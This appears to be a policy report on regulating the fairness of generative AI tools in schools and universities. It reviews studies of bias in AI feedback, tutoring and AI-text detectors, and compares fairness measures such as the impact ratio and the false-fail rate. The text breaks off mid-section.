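# Regulating the fairness and ethical standards of generative AI tools used in education

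## How generative AI tools reach students, and who can set rules for them

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or speech in response to a request. ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot are the best-known examples. A generative AI tool for education is often one of these systems, or a similar one, with added software for teaching, marking or study. Such tools are now common. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports from a Gallup survey that 59% of American school educators used AI tools last year. *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (Common Sense Media, 2026), published in August, reports that 70% of American teenagers used AI for schoolwork.

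Rules have come more slowly and less evenly than the tools. The European Union wrote requirements for AI in education and then postponed them. The US federal government withdrew its guidance on AI bias in schools. England's education ministry is consulting on a certification scheme for education technology (Lucas 2026, *Ed tech certification scheme*). In September 2026, for one year, New York City barred most student-facing AI up to eighth grade and Los Angeles suspended generative AI for all of its roughly 378,000 students (Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo and Karpas 2026, *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy*). One worry behind these efforts is unequal treatment, since studies have found that the tools can treat students differently by sex, race, language or disability.

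Institutions and students put the tools to five main uses. Tutoring tools answer students' questions and lead them through problems. Feedback tools comment on drafts, and marking tools score work against a mark scheme. Teachers use lesson-planning tools to write worksheets, slides and quizzes. Detection tools estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a passage. They need not generate anything, but they are included here because institutions buy them too and a wrong result affects a student. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates and found that 42% said the risk of being accused of cheating put them off AI. One respondent complained that "people with good literacy skills often get accused of AI".

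### What each party in the chain can see and change

The supply chain for a hypothetical tool that marks fourteen-year-olds' geography essays starts with the model developer, the company that trained the underlying model. The developer chose the training data, shaped how the model responds in general, and decides when to release and retire versions. It can run any test it likes on the model, but it knows very little about how the model is used to mark these essays. Requests arrive from a business customer, often under terms that limit what the developer may keep or look at, and the developer doesn't learn what mark a good geography teacher would have given.

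The supplier turns the model into a marking product. It picks the model, writes the instructions that accompany every essay (the mark scheme, the scale, the tone of the comments) and builds the screens that teachers see. It can rewrite those instructions overnight, but if it rents the model from someone else, it generally can't retrain the model or inspect its internal workings. The supplier can see every essay and mark across all its customers, so it is best placed to notice patterns in the marking. But it seldom knows which writers are disabled or learned English late.

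The school holds the records on language, sex and disability, chooses the tool, and decides whether the tool's marks count. But a year group might include only a dozen second-language writers, too few to distinguish bias in the tool from chance. Many institutions also lack expertise. According to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), many US districts lack the capacity to evaluate suppliers' claims or to negotiate contracts that protect them against bias. *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index as finding that half of schools have no AI policy.

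Teachers see the essay, the mark and the student, and can overrule the tool if the school lets them. But they never see the mark the tool would have given the same essay from a different student. Students see only their own mark and comments, and may not know that a machine produced either.

Different parties therefore hold the facts that would prove unequal treatment, but England's Department for Education has at least decided who is responsible for the whole supply chain. Its *Generative AI* product safety standards, last updated in January 2026, acknowledge that some standards "need to be met further up the supply chain" and make the supplier that deals with the school responsible for assuring them. This is reasonable because the school has a contract only with that supplier. But it also means that a small company must vouch for a much larger company's model, which it can test only from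 the outside and which the larger company may change. The ministry therefore expects suppliers to test each new model before release.

### Three routes into the classroom

How much control an institution has depends on how the tool got in.

Institutions buy some tools under contract from a named supplier, and these usually include controls for administrators. According to Advance HE, a UK higher education body, UK students in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey most often named ChatGPT as a tool their university provides, followed by Copilot. Others mentioned Grammarly, Turnitin and models that universities had built themselves. A contract gives the institution some influence over the supplier but does not guarantee good conduct. The Federation of American Scientists cites the Los Angeles school district, which signed with a start-up that later misused student data.

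Other tools arrive as features inside software that the institution already runs. A routine update can add an AI button to a learning platform or word processor without anyone at the school deciding to adopt AI, and the contract may predate the feature by years. The Department for Education asks developers to review a product's stated purpose whenever they add a feature and to flag any change in its uses, but this helps only if someone at the school reads the notice. According to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026), the department's proposed certification scheme would cover both AI tutoring tools and management information systems, the databases in which schools keep pupil records. This breadth matters if vendors keep adding AI features to software that schools bought for other purposes.

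Students also use public chatbots on their own accounts, where the school has no contract, no control over the settings and no log of use. Many students use this route. In Stephenson and Armstrong's poll, 94% of undergraduates had used generative AI for assessed work, while 38% said that their institution provides AI tools. At least 56% of undergraduates therefore use AI for assessed work without knowing of a tool their university offers, though some may have a campus licence they don't know about. This route also has a fairness problem that is separate from how any tool behaves. Among students from managerial and professional households, 59% had used AI to generate text, compared with 51% of those from households where the main earner does manual work or is unemployed. Stephenson and Armstrong could not explain the difference, and note that ChatGPT has a free version.

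Students can get the same product by more than one of these routes. A student using ChatGPT through a campus licence may have a different model and different terms from a student using a free personal account. A rule that names only the product misses these differences, so rules tend to apply to the account instead. For example, the Department for Education expects content moderation to work on any device, including a student's own phone, when the student signs in through an institutional account but not a personal one.

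### Who can make rules

No single body governs all three routes. The main ones, with the power that each holds, are these:

- Education ministries publish standards, attach conditions to public money and propose laws. England's ministry intends to run its certification scheme itself, and ministers have said that participation may become a legal requirement if uptake is low, Lucas reports. In the United States much of this role falls to the states. About 35 have adopted policies or guidance on AI, and Hendrix and colleagues describe most of it as soft, often leaving teachers to decide what students may use.
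- Exam regulators set the conditions under which exam boards award qualifications. Ofqual, England's regulator, has consulted on rules for on-screen GCSE and A-level exams, and plans to subject written coursework to far more scrutiny because of AI, according to Dyson (2026), in *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*.
- University regulators, such as the Office for Students in England, set conditions that universities must meet to stay registered and can fine those that breach them. They have no direct hold on a university's suppliers.
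- Data protection authorities can order a company or a school to change or stop its use of personal data, and can fine it. A report by Britain's authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, on recurring compliance gaps among education technology companies prompted the certification plan.
- Equality and civil rights authorities investigate discrimination. In Britain this is the Equality and Human Rights Commission. In the US Department of Education it is the Office for Civil Rights, whose last resort is to cut off federal funds.
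- Consumer protection agencies act against misleading claims and unsafe products, so their reach extends to chatbots that no school chose. The US Federal Trade Commission pursues deceptive marketing, and Britain's product safety office has begun to track AI in consumer goods, as it sets out in OPSS's *AI's Evolving Role in Product Safety* (2025).
- School districts approve, restrict or ban tools in their own schools, as New York City and Los Angeles did.
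- Universities write their own misconduct rules, buy their own tools and decide whether a detector's score counts as evidence against a student.

### What "fair" means here

In the geography essays discussed earlier, two students explain why towns flood. Both say that tarmac stops rain soaking into the ground, so the water reaches the river sooner and the river rises faster. One student grew up speaking English, while the other learned it at eleven and writes "the rain go quick in the river". The mark scheme has points for geography and none for grammar, so a careful teacher gives both essays 14 out of 20, but the tool gives the first 14 and the second 11.

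When two students do equally well at what a mark should measure, it is unfair for one to get a lower mark. A tool can cause this without anyone intending it and without any information about either student's first language, because the wording of an essay is enough to produce the gap. This kind of harm is called disparate impact in US law and indirect discrimination in British and EU law.

Whether the three lost points are unfair depends on what the mark is for. In an English language exam, they might be appropriate. A difference in average marks is also weak evidence of unfairness, since students who arrived in the country recently may have had less teaching in geography too. The relevant comparison is between students whose work deserves the same mark, and the formal measures of fairness mostly make that comparison precise.

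Rule-makers usually combine fairness with five other standards. Transparency means that the supplier states what the tool is for and backs its claims with evidence. Human oversight means that a person can review and overturn what the tool produces, and the Federation of American Scientists distinguishes tools that support a decision from tools that make it. Privacy covers what data the tool collects about students and who may use that data. A rule against manipulation bars a tool from exploiting a student's feelings, and the Department for Education discourages products from using phrases such as "I think", except in a framed role-play. Protection of learning means that the tool should not do the student's thinking. Under the Department's standards, an AI tutor should start with hints and show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt.

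Some of these rules work against fairness. Checking whether a tool marks down second-language writers requires knowing who they are, but privacy rules push suppliers to hold as little such information as they can. The learning standards pose a smaller problem. The Department for Education wants products to detect when students let the tool do their thinking, and it lists pasting text into an answer box as one sign. A disabled student who dictates an answer in another program and pastes it in would trigger the same signal.

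### When a rule can be enforced

A fairness requirement does little for the student with 11 out of 20 unless someone can enforce it. Enforcement depends on a named duty-holder, a requirement that someone can check, a checker with access and capacity, and a consequence for breach. A rule that lacks any one of these is hard to enforce, even if the other three are strong.

A district policy that read "AI marking must be free from bias" would make no one responsible for meeting it. The developer, the supplier, the school and the teacher all contribute to the mark, so each could blame another. New York City's draft guidance of March 2026 had a milder form of this problem. It put almost all student use into a "yellow" category, meaning use with caution, and left the decisions to individual teachers. Hendrix and colleagues report that teachers objected because a student could go from a class that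 allowed every chatbot to one that allowed hardly any.

The Department for Education addresses its standards to developers and suppliers, but compliance is hard to check. The standards call for "sufficient testing with a diverse and realistic range of potential users" without defining "sufficient". A supplier that tried its marking tool on six volunteers could claim to comply, as could one that ran ten thousand essays through it, and an inspector would have no basis for rejecting the first claim.

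No one outside a supplier has to check its claim to meet the ministry's standards. The ministry updated those standards on 19 January 2026, and nine days later Teachmate (2026), which reports more than 380,000 educators among its users, published a table setting out how it meets each one. The table may well be accurate, and the company's executives knew the standards well because they had helped the ministry develop them, but schools have only the company's word for it. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten education technology platforms and gave evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, argues that this weakness is general because current approaches rely on documents and do not test how systems behave in real conditions. Most schools could not run such tests even if suppliers gave them the logs.

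A contract might require the supplier to compare the marks of first- and second-language writers each year and send the results to the district. If the comparison shows a three-point gap, even a capable official can only write a letter of complaint unless the contract lets the district withhold payment, demand a repair or leave early.

A rule can pass the test and still not be a good one. A ban does well on all four parts, since a head teacher can see whether a class is using a chatbot and stop it. But New York City's ban covers only tools that students use. It does not apply to a teacher who marks essays with AI after school, so the second student still gets 11.

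## Where these tools treat students unequally

The three-mark gap between the two geography essays is an invented example. Researchers have mostly measured the comments a tool writes on an essay, the help it gives in a tutoring session, and how often a detector flags honest work, rather than marks. For feedback and tutoring, they usually run a paired test, which gives a tool the same student work twice and changes only a sign of the student's group. Because the work is identical, a consistent difference in the results must come from that sign. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) reviews 70 empirical studies of language models (the AI models that produce text) in education and lists bias as a risk alongside invented facts, privacy problems and over-reliance.

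### Comments that change with the student described

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) is the most detailed test of written feedback. It used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, half about compulsory community service and half about whether aliens built a face-shaped landform on Mars. Four models commented on every essay: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, and a large and a small version of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers asked each model to act as a middle school English teacher and help the student revise, then repeated the request with one sentence added, such as "The student is Asian" or "The student has a learning disability designation".

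For each description, they found the 20 words that most distinguished the resulting comments and calculated their share of the feedback, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic. The table gives that share across the four models, adjusted for the essay's quality and the student's real background.

| Description added | Some of the 20 words | No description | With the description | With the contrasting description |
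|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below academic standards | spelling, unclear, proofread | 10.6% | 13.0% | 6.4% (exceeds standards) |
| English language learner | vocabulary, tense, mistake | 4.9% | 8.7% | not tested |
| Learning disability | try, easier, simpler | 3.3% | 6.6% | not tested |
| Black | powerful, experience, systemic | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% (White) |
| Hispanic | family, cultural, English | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% (White) |
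| Asian | respect, culture, academic | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% (White) |
| Female | love, empathy, feel | 6.1% | 6.7% | 5.7% (male) |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, interesting | 5.8% | 10.1% | 6.8% (motivated) |

When a student was described as learning English, the models wrote more about spelling and grammar and used words such as "evidence", "argument" and "counterargument" less often. The essay was the same, so a student with a weak argument would have received less feedback on it. Comments for students described as Black contained more praise and more invitations to write from experience. GPT-3.5 suggested that one of these students consider how community service could "empower you and your peers as young Black leaders". When the students were described as White, comments on the same essays contained more requests for evidence and precise claims.

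These figures probably overstate the differences, because the researchers chose the 20 words for being common in the feedback they then measured, so some increase was bound to appear. Differences in feedback are also not always a fault. Tan and colleagues accept that adapting feedback may be better than ignoring who the student is, and some students with a learning disability do want shorter sentences. The stronger complaint is that the adaptations left less room for advice on reasoning. Whether students learned less as a result is unknown, because no students took part.

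When the researchers replaced the descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, some of the same language appeared, but the effects were much weaker, less consistent and often noisy. The findings on race and sex also depended more on the assignment. The word lists for identity overlapped by 24–38% between the two essay topics, compared with 63–72% for learning needs and motivation. A marking or feedback tool will often have only a student's name. But Tan and colleagues point out that a tool connected to a school's record system may receive disability, language and attainment data without a teacher typing it in.

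Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, studied gender alone. They tested six models, which were GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama-3-8B, and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They picked 600 student essays that contained gendered words and ran two experiments. In the first, they changed male words to female ones in 300 essays, so that "he" became "she" and "cowboy" became "cowgirl", and did the reverse in the other 300. In the second, they left the essays unchanged and told the model that the writer was John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school, or Alex at a mixed school.

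They then converted each piece of feedback into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together, and measured the distance between the two versions. To check whether chance could explain a gap, they ran a randomisation test, shuffling the group labels 5,000 times and comparing the real distance with the shuffled ones. They report effect sizes as Cohen's d, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

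Replacing male words with female ones changed the feedback of all six models, with effects between 0.26 and 0.29. Replacing female words with male ones changed none of them significantly, although on a second distance measure the changes for two models were barely significant, with effects below 0.03. Naming the writer's gender affected only some of the models. The difference in feedback between John and Emily was 0.20 for GPT-5 mini, 0.62 for GPT-4o mini and 1.19 for Llama-3-8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro and both DeepSeek models showed no significant difference between any two of the names John, Emily and Alex, with effect sizes of 0.000. Rerunning 300 essays without edits barely changed the feedback, so ordinary randomness does not explain the larger gaps.

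The distance between two comments shows that they differ, but not that either is worse. The word swap also changes what the essay is about and leaves the writer's sex unstated. An essay that calls Luke, a seagoing cowboy in the set reading, "she" departs from the source, and a good teacher might comment on that. John, Emily and Alex differ in school as well as in sex. Du and colleagues read samples from two models and concluded that girls got more directive feedback, but their own counts of phrases supporting the student's choice are close. GPT-4o mini used 28 such phrases per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, whose gender was unstated. The study offers good evidence that feedback changes with gender, but much weaker evidence that it holds girls back.

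### Tutors and behaviour plans

A tutoring session has more places for unequal treatment, since the tutor decides at every turn how much help to give. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five tutors: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, TutorRL-7B (a version of Qwen further trained for teaching), a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and GPT-5-mini. Each tutor worked through up to 907 maths questions and 500 each in physics and chemistry with a simulated student, played by another copy of Llama. The student's instructions stayed the same throughout, while the tutor's varied by a sentence giving the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income.

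Another model scored every tutor turn on five yes-or-no points, including whether the tutor spotted the mistake, gave away the answer, or corrected the student in a suitable tone. For each question, the researchers compared the two groups' scores and summarised the result as a number from 0 (neither group comes out ahead) to 1 (one group always does). They treat a gap of 0.10 or more as large enough to matter. A gap of 0.28 on a single measure means that about 64% of the differences, weighted by size, go one way and 36% the other.

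The largest gaps came from language and immigration. In physics, stating the student's first language produced an average gap of 0.28 for the DeepSeek tutor and 0.21 for GPT-5-mini, and stating immigration background produced a gap of 0.22 for DeepSeek. Gender and income mattered less, and no tutor had gaps above 0.10 on all four characteristics in any subject. In maths the gaps were mainly in how well the tutor broke a problem into steps, while in physics and chemistry they were more in the tone of corrections. These averages ignore direction, so they show that tutors treated the groups differently but not which group had the better lesson. A small average can also be noise, because positive and negative errors don't cancel.

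Two results suggest that one test is not enough to approve a tutor. Llama-3.1-8B looked the fairest when it received an explicit description of the student, with a gap above 0.10 in only one of twelve combinations of subject and student characteristic. When it received only the student's name, its gap in physics reached 0.21, larger than any GPT-5-mini showed with names. Extra training in teaching reduced some of TutorRL's gaps in tone, but its first-language gap was wider than the original Qwen model's in all three subjects, rising in maths from 0.07 to 0.14.

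Zhao and colleagues used a simulated student partly to avoid exposing children to biased teaching, and they acknowledge that real learners make different errors and ask for help differently. They also say their benchmark is not a certification of fairness.

Earlier studies found different kinds of unfairness. Warr and others (2024), cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that ChatGPT gave more authoritative feedback to students it could infer belonged to a racial minority, whereas the models in Tan's study gave Black students more praise and less criticism. A rule that prohibits only harsh feedback would not address the second problem.

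Teachers also ask AI assistants for behaviour plans, which set out how staff should respond to a student who disrupts lessons. A biased plan could do more damage than a biased comment because it affects discipline, but there is less evidence about plans. Tan and colleagues cite an August 2025 Chalkbeat news report on a study that found racial bias in what AI teacher assistants suggest for struggling students. That is reason enough to test the plans, but it does not give a figure for setting a limit.

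### Detectors and second-language writers

Detectors label text as human-written or machine-written, so their mistakes are easier to count. The usual measure is the false-positive rate, the share of human writing they label as machine-written.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known finding, from a test of detectors on essays that learners had written for TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The detectors misclassified more than half of the essays as machine-written, according to *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025). The explanation at the time was perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict the next word. Learners tend to use common words in simple sentences, and detectors mistook this predictable writing for machine writing. But the study used only 179 student essays, according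 to *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025), and detectors have changed since.

Stowe and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English learners, and compared the results by sex, race, family income and English-learner status. Of the 64 combinations of detector and characteristic, 12 showed a gap that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. The gaps had no consistent direction except for English learners. Four detectors flagged English learners' essays markedly more often, and none flagged them markedly less often. Most detectors flagged poorer students' essays less often than those of better-off students.

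Three of the four detectors with a marked gap against English learners were also poor at telling student essays from machine-written ones. They scored 0.26, 0.48 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Desklib, the most accurate at 0.994, gave English learners and other students almost identical scores. Basu and colleagues, who work for the company that makes Grammarly, found a larger gap when they tested Desklib on one of the same essay collections. It classified 77% of English learners' essays correctly, against 85% for other students. They kept Desklib's default cut-off, whereas Stowe and colleagues first tuned each detector's cut-off on 1,000 sample essays, which may account for some of the disagreement.

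The choice of detector matters more than anything else in this literature. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced many of them. The false-positive rates ran from 0% to 100% on the same documents. The researchers also had a second version of each manuscript, which a native-speaking editor had corrected. Editing raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% and cut another's from 17% to 8%. A student who pays for polishing may therefore be safer or more exposed, depending on which detector the university bought. (One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.)

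Current commercial detectors look better on unaided writing. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. It flagged virtually none of the essays submitted before ChatGPT, and its false-positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. However, the researchers counted only high-confidence verdicts, GPTZero gave them free access, and applicants to a competitive master's programme write better English than most fourteen-year-old learners. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) likewise concludes that carefully developed detectors need not be biased, but that their accuracy drops sharply on short answers.

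Learners may now face a greater risk from using AI to edit or translate their writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that when AI lightly edited published abstracts, the detector Pangram flagged 64–80% of them and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. After a "humanizer" tool disguised AI rewrites, more than 96% got past both detectors. A student who drafts in her own words and uses AI to translate a few sentences could therefore be accused, while a classmate who generates the whole essay and disguises it is not. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) tested GPTZero and two other tools on texts that included AI-polished abstracts, and found that errors fell disproportionately on non-native speakers. A detector cannot be judged without the institution's rules on AI editing and translation, because those rules determine which flags are errors.

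Evidence from other languages weakens the 2023 explanation. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found that non-native speakers' Czech was no more predictable than native speakers', and that three types of detector showed no systematic bias against non-native writers. For Russian, *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) argues that researchers look for inequality in who the writer is and neglect the conditions in which the text was written. For instance, if learners wrote their essays in a timed exam and native speakers wrote theirs as homework, a detector might be reacting to the exam. All the feedback and tutoring studies cited above used English, so they offer little guidance to a ministry whose schools teach in another language.

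There is less evidence on disability. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general ones. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums as AI-generated and 1.5% of the others. The gap persisted when the researchers cut every post to 300 words, but they could not confirm who was autistic, and the detector dates from 2019. In Basu and colleagues' data, Desklib was slightly less accurate on disabled students' essays than on other students' (81% against 84%). Another detector was much less accurate on disabled students' essays, and a third was more accurate. Disabled students' reports of false accusations are plausible, but nobody has yet measured the problem well with a detector that schools now use.

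### Teachers are biased too

A supplier can fairly ask whether its tool is worse than the teacher it assists. Much of the bias in the tools' feedback copies human habits. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that teachers, especially White teachers, over-praise minority students' work and hold back criticism for fear of appearing racist. Other studies they cite link lower expectations to stereotypes about English learners and students with learning disabilities. But none of the three feedback and tutoring studies had teachers respond to the same work under the same descriptions, so they cannot show whether a tool is more or less biased than a teacher. They also collected no marks, so they do not show how a tool and a human marker would compare on the geography essays.

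People vary widely in how accurately they judge whether a student used AI. The expert readers in Stowe and colleagues' study were right 45–53% of the time, about the same as chance, though they showed no significant bias against any group. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a test in which five people who used language models daily made one error on 300 articles, but few teachers will be that accurate. Accusations, whatever their source, may also fall unevenly. In a 2023 survey cited by Chambers and Kelley, 10% of American teenagers reported being falsely accused of using AI, and the share among Black teenagers was twice that among white and Latino teenagers.

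Isley and colleagues found that admissions essays improved after ChatGPT's release, most of all for international applicants and mainly in grammar, style and clarity. Those applicants had probably started behind in these areas, so AI probably helped them catch up. But it did not help them get in, as each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points, after adjustment for the rest of the file. In a separate exercise, staff gave lower ratings to essays they suspected of being AI-written, but GPTZero did not class about a third of those essays as AI. By 2025, 69% of international applicants had submitted at least one AI-written essay, against 39% of domestic ones, so an informal penalty of this kind would fall mostly on international applicants. The programme had banned AI, and penalising a breach is not unfair in itself. But the programme had no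 procedure for deciding who had broken the ban, and applicants could not contest a reader's suspicion.

### What a rule can count

As of December 2026, none of the models in the feedback and tutoring studies is still its maker's best, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are several generations old. The studies therefore cannot show whether a tool on sale now is biased. Some of the models may still be running in classrooms, because anyone can keep using a downloadable model such as Llama, and small models are cheap. Waiting for better models is also risky. In Du and colleagues' word-swap experiment, GPT-5 mini reacted about as strongly as the much older Llama-3-8B, and Zhao and colleagues found that the more capable tutors had wider gaps when given information about the student. All three teams also sent their requests straight to the model. A supplier's own instructions could reduce the bias or add to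 it, so regulators need tests of the finished tool.

Some results of such a test are easy to turn into a rule. An inspector can run essays from before ChatGPT through a detector and compare the rates of false accusation between groups. An inspector can also check whether two marks for the same essay match. Park and colleagues' range of 0% to 100% also suggests that approval should cover a named detector, version and cut-off, because a statement about detectors in general will be wrong about many of them.

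Unequal treatment is harder to measure in written comments. Suppose a tool praises Emily's confidence but advises John to add evidence from the article. One such pair of comments proves little, and there is no obvious number of pairs at which a tool becomes unfair. A rule requiring identical comments would also forbid simpler wording for a student who needs it. Evaluators can still count how many comments address the argument and how many address spelling, which reflects what the student loses better than counting warm words does.

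Tone can be scored too, if people first agree on what they are scoring. Zhao and colleagues judged a correction by whether it avoided both discouraging the student and falsely reassuring them. Their three annotators, all researchers in AI and education, needed four workshops to agree on the wording of the scoring guide before they used it on 180 tutor turns.

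## Writing a fairness requirement that can be checked

To write a fairness requirement, the rule-maker must decide what to score, which groups of students to compare, which measure of fairness to use, how large a gap is too large, and whose judgment determines what the work deserved. These choices can change the result, because a tool can pass one sensible measure and fail another on the same essays.

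### Four ways to measure a gap

The impact ratio compares how often two groups get a good result:

impact ratio = the group's pass rate ÷ the pass rate of the best-placed group

A ratio of 1 means that the groups pass equally often. The best-known limit is four-fifths, or 0.8, which comes from guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978 for employers choosing staff. Some marks have no pass line. For scores of that kind, a New York City rule on hiring software, set out in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), counts the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone. (DCWP is the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.)

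The standardised difference in mean marks compares the tool with human markers, one group at a time:

standardised difference = (the group's mean mark from the tool − its mean mark from humans) ÷ the standard deviation of all the human marks

The standard deviation measures how spread out the marks are. Suppose that human marks for the geography essays, out of 20, have a standard deviation of 4, and that the tool gives second-language writers three marks too few on average. The standardised difference is then −0.75. Testing programmes commonly set the limit at 0.10 or 0.15, according to *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a guide from ETS, the American organisation behind the TOEFL test. Those limits equal 0.4 or 0.6 of a mark on the geography essays.

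The false-fail rate covers only students whose work was good enough:

false-fail rate = essays that deserved to pass but that the tool failed ÷ all essays that deserved to pass

A fairness requirement compares this rate between groups.

A paired test needs no human marks, because each essay serves as its own comparison:

average difference = the sum, over all essays, of (mark with one sign − mark with the other sign) ÷ the number of essays

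An average difference of −0.3 means that adding "the student is learning English" lowers marks by an average of 0.3. But opposite errors cancel out in an average, so a tool that added two marks to half the essays and took two from the other half would have an average difference of zero. The requirement should therefore also limit the share of essays whose mark changes, after allowing for how often marks change when the supplier runs the same essay twice.

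### One tool, opposite verdicts

Imagine a tool that marks 500 essays from each of two groups, with human markers marking the same essays.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Essays that humans passed | 400 | 370 |
| Essays that the tool passed | 400 | 330 |
| Humans passed, tool failed | 20 | 55 |
| Humans failed, tool passed | 20 | 15 |

The tool passes 80% of group A and 66% of group B, so the impact ratio is 0.66 ÷ 0.80 = 0.825, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The false-fail rate is 20 ÷ 400 = 5% in group A and 55 ÷ 370 = about 15% in group B. The tool would therefore fail a requirement that these rates differ by no more than five percentage points.

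The tool is three times as likely to fail a good essay from group B as one from group A, even though its passes are equally reliable for both groups. Of the essays it passed, humans had also passed 380 out of 400 in group A and 315 out of 330 in group B, about 95% in each. The supplier could also truthfully cite this figure in the tool's defence.

The measures give different results because they count different students. The impact ratio includes everyone and ignores whether the work deserved to pass. Humans passed 80% of group A and 74% of group B, so a tool that agreed with them on every essay would make no false fails but would still have an impact ratio of 0.925. A rule that required 0.95 would reject that tool, and the supplier could comply only by passing weak essays from group B or failing good ones from group A. The 95% figure has a similar limit. When the groups differ in the share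 of essays that deserve to pass, a tool that makes both kinds of mistake cannot have the same false-fail rate, the same rate of wrongly passing weak essays and the same share of correct passes for both groups.

For marking, the false-fail rate should take priority, because it compares students whose work deserves the same result. The impact ratio is still useful as a first warning, since anyone with the pass lists can calculate it.

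Fairness measures can also give conflicting results on real marks. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French essays, used three measures: whether the tool's errors were larger for some groups, whether the errors leaned in one direction, and whether students with equal human marks got different marks from the tool. None showed bias by gender, task or candidates' language on the main collection. On the essays where human markers agreed least, however, two measures flagged one model for language bias and the third flagged another. The gaps were small, and no bias appeared on a separate collection of essays. But a supplier that could choose its measure after seeing the results could usually find one that made its tool look fair, so the requirement has to specify the measure in advance.

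The four-fifths limit is weak in other ways too. If 80% of group A pass, group B's pass rate can fall to 64% without breaching it. The limit works even less well for rare harms. If a detector wrongly accuses 1% of one group and 4% of another, the shares not wrongly accused are 99% and 96%. Their ratio is 0.97, well within the limit, although one group is four times as likely to be wrongly accused. A requirement for detectors should compare the false accusation rates directly.

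The threshold has also lost official support in the field where it began. In December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, approved a final rule rescinding the 1978 guidelines, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) from SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff. The National Law Review reports that the agency planned for the change to take effect in January 2027 and said it would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. The guidelines never covered the marking of schoolwork, so a ministry or district can still adopt 0.8 or any other figure, but it will have to justify the figure without relying on them.

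### When the human marks are biased

The false-fail rate and the standardised difference both treat human marks as correct, so a tool that reproduces a gap in those marks can look fair on both measures. *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them* (Knox, 2026) cites a study in which an AI grader gave Black students' essays lower scores than Asian students', reproducing a gap in the human scores.

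Suppose 30 of the 130 group B essays that humans failed in the example deserved to pass. A tool that copied the human marks exactly would have a measured false-fail rate of zero but a true rate of 7.5% (30 ÷ 400). If the example's tool also failed those 30 essays, its true rate in group B would be about 21% (85 ÷ 400) instead of the measured 15%.

It can be hard to tell whether a gap in scores reflects bias. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tested a downloadable model on TOEFL essays and found that its marks were consistently too high or too low for writers with certain first languages, which the overall accuracy figures did not show. The gap was steady enough to measure and correct, but the study could not establish whether it came from bias or from real differences in the writers' English. A correction makes sense only if the cause is bias.

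A requirement can at least set a standard for the human marks. ETS asks for evidence that markers follow the mark scheme, are not biased as a group, and receive essays effectively at random. ETS also finds that when two human markers agree poorly (below 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), a scoring model built on their marks is nearly always too inaccurate to use. Two people should therefore mark each test essay independently, and the requirement should state how well they must agree.

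Removing names does not make the marking blind, because grammar such as "the rain go quick in the river" can still suggest a student's language background. An institution can run a paired test on its markers as well as on the tool. A language specialist corrects the grammar in a set of geography essays without changing the geography, and each marker sees only one version of any essay. If the corrected versions earn more marks for geography, the markers need retraining before their marks can serve as the benchmark.

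### Limits, procedures and disclosure

A rule-maker who has chosen a measure must also decide what to require of the supplier. The rule can set a limit on outcomes, require the supplier to follow a process, or require it to disclose the results.

A limit on outcomes might require that no group's false-fail rate exceed 8% and that no two groups' rates differ by more than five percentage points. This is the easiest kind of rule to enforce once the rates are known, but measuring them takes a lot of work. If two people mark each of 1,000 essays and each spends ten minutes per essay, the marking takes more than 300 hours, and someone must also find out which group each writer belongs to.

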